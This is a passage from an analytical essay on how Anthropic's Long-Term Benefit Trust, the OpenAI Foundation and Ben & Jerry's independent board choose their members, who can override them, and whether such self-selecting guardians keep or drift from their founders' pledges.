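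These experiments were about military resolve, and people answering a survey may reason differently from investors or job applicants. If the pattern holds for companies, a new chief executive would inherit most of a lab's good reputation if a board had made the decisions under written rules, but much less if one founder had made them. Elon Musk's successor at xAI would probably inherit very little of his reputation, good or bad.

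A leader's personal reputation can still encourage honesty if somebody can remove the leader. In Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith's model (*Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-Specific Punishments*, 2000), other countries refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but start again once that leader is gone. Citizens then have a reason to dismiss a cheat, which gives leaders a reason to keep their word. The argument fails where leaders are secure, as Sam Altman proved to be at OpenAI in 2023.

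### Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors

Founders who don't want to rely on their successors' self-interest can try to choose those successors. Anthropic has given that choice to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so they don't profit directly from the value of Anthropic's name, and they gain nothing from a broken pledge either. They must be moved by conviction or by concern for their own reputations.

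The trust can elect four of the seven directors, and the founders' special share controls the vote for the other three. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use that share, its vote generally follows that of the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The founders can't pass on their power. Their share lapses once fewer than three of them remain, even if loyal executives replace them. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the founders have in effect made the trustees their successors.

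According to Zinner, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. KSL reports that the committee includes co-founder Daniela Amodei, so at least one founder hears about an appointment in advance. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

The founders had much more say at the start. According to a report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms.

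Some of the replacements haven't lasted long either. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if they own no shares.

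The trust can lose its board majority if it leaves seats empty. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in October, loops found. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei had the deciding vote for months.

### Who can overrule the trust?

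When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the worry that this makes the trust useless whenever stockholders disagree with it.

The details stayed private for a long time. The company's September 2026 certificate of incorporation let the trust's special share become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. From this, loops inferred that any power to end the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

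The October filing appears to have changed who holds the override. It creates a class of shares with no claim on profits. These shares go only to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The investors who bought ordinary shares in November have little say, because the founders can outvote them on general matters.

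A lab's investors and employees have different stakes in its old pledges. Investors lose money when a safety review delays a model. So do employees who own shares, but they may also have joined because of the pledge. However, hiring can change the employees' vote within a few years, and most of Anthropic's staff joined after it promised to pause.

The filing also provides for the trust to lose its share altogether, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

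### OpenAI's guardians would have to remove themselves

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, so on paper it has more power over succession than Anthropic's trust does. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors.

If nobody has left since the latest appointments, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also have a vote on the company's board. Replacing that board would take six votes, at least four of them from people who sit on it. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps choose the directors who supervise him. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, so they can decline to reappoint a director without voting on their own jobs.

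An advantage of overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings learn about problems an outside trustee might never hear of. Anthropic's trustees don't run the company day to day and depend on what its directors and executives tell them. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can judge releases with some independence, but they can't substitute for a full board.

### Ben & Jerry's board outlived the sale, but not its owners' patience

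Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. As part of the sale, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members, protect the brand's social mission and have the power to overrule Unilever on matters of that mission. For two decades, Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, several American states then sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months. The licence decision did not cause all of that fall, since investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for a large consumer health business in January 2022.

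Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's board, which it couldn't easily remove. In 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's products in Israel, which the board had tried to stop. The board sued, and the two sides settled that December. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza. Unilever replaced the brand's chief executive, David Stever, in 2025. Ben & Jerry's said Unilever was punishing him for supporting the brand's activism, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned later that year.

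In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the dispute. Magnum announced that month that directors of Ben & Jerry's could serve for no more than nine years, which made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving members ineligible. An owner who introduces term limits during a dispute is choosing which guardians must leave, even though such limits are a sensible way to keep a board from growing stale.

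More than twenty years after the sale, the board still kept to the purpose for which the founders created it, although the founders hadn't chosen all of its members. So founders can set up a body whose later members take an old promise seriously, but these founders couldn't give that body control of the company.

### Comparing the three

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter compared these arrangements in a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Gioino reports that they count only three companies that have ever given guardians the power to override investors. "Ben & Jerry's risk" is their term for the risk that such guardians hurt investors and also defeat their own mission.

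| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ben & Jerry's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses new guardians | The other trustees | The Foundation's other directors | The other independent directors, now within the owner's term limits |
| What they control | Four of seven board seats | Every seat on the company's board | The brand's social mission, but not the parent company |
| Do they also run the company? | No | Mostly the same people on both boards | No |
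| Who can get around them | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading | Staff and investors did in 2023 by threatening to leave | The owner, by selling rights or changing the rules |

Fried and Reiter's second example of the risk is OpenAI's 2023 board. After it tried to dismiss Altman, the directors most worried about safety lost their seats. Fried told Gioino that the current directors are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thinks anyone designing such a board must "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

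He prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, when he spoke in June, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He calls this a kill switch and expects trustees who know about it to avoid a confrontation. He also thinks the trust could do less damage because it controls only part of the board. But the October filing came after these remarks, and if the override now belongs to founders and employees, investors have lost much of the protection he praised.

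Fried mainly asks whether investors can accept guardians, but a safeguard for investors can weaken a promise. Suppose dropping a pledge would make a lab's shares worth 5% more. If the shareholders who would gain can also dismiss the guardians, the pledge is hardly safer than it would be with an ordinary board. Three companies are also too few to show that guardians usually fail. Later events only partly fit his account of OpenAI, since its safety committee has asked for delays and the Foundation has appointed Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee.

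### A body that chooses itself can drift

Trustees who choose their own successors may gradually be replaced by people who care less about the pledge they are meant to protect. For example, the remaining trustees might prefer slightly more practical candidates, so that each new trustee cares 95% as much about the pledge as their predecessor. After ten successions, the holder of a seat would care only about 60% as much as the first, although no single appointment would have looked like a betrayal.

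Anthropic's trust shows possible signs of this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 the four trustees were Shah, who runs a global health charity; the head of a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei praised his judgment about how advanced AI would affect workers and economies. All four are distinguished but, unlike Christiano, none has made a career of AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

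This may be a reasonable choice rather than drift. A trust that selects directors for a company worth more than a trillion dollars may need people who can judge executives more than people who can judge models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was a reasonable choice or drift, because the trust doesn't publish its reasons. There is also no public sign that the trustees resisted when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

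The opposite danger is that the trustees never change their minds. If they renew terms by the same majority vote they use for appointments, three who agree could replace the other two within a year and then choose every later trustee. A mistaken pledge would survive as well as a good one. Jefferson's complaint about the dead governing the living would apply, and those predecessors would also have chosen the people who judge whether to keep the pledge.

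Fried's kill switch is one reply to both problems, because it lets outsiders correct the body if it goes badly wrong. Another is that guardians only have to do better than an ordinary board, which also drifts, and probably faster, because its members answer to whoever owns the shares at the time.

A pledge that can be overridden is safest when overriding it requires agreement from people who have different reasons to want it gone. Founders may want to drop a review that delays their favourite product, while employees may care more about why they joined. If both groups want to drop the review, there is a fair chance that pledging it was a mistake. But if founders and employees both have most of their wealth in the company's shares, they may also agree because dropping the review would make them both richer.
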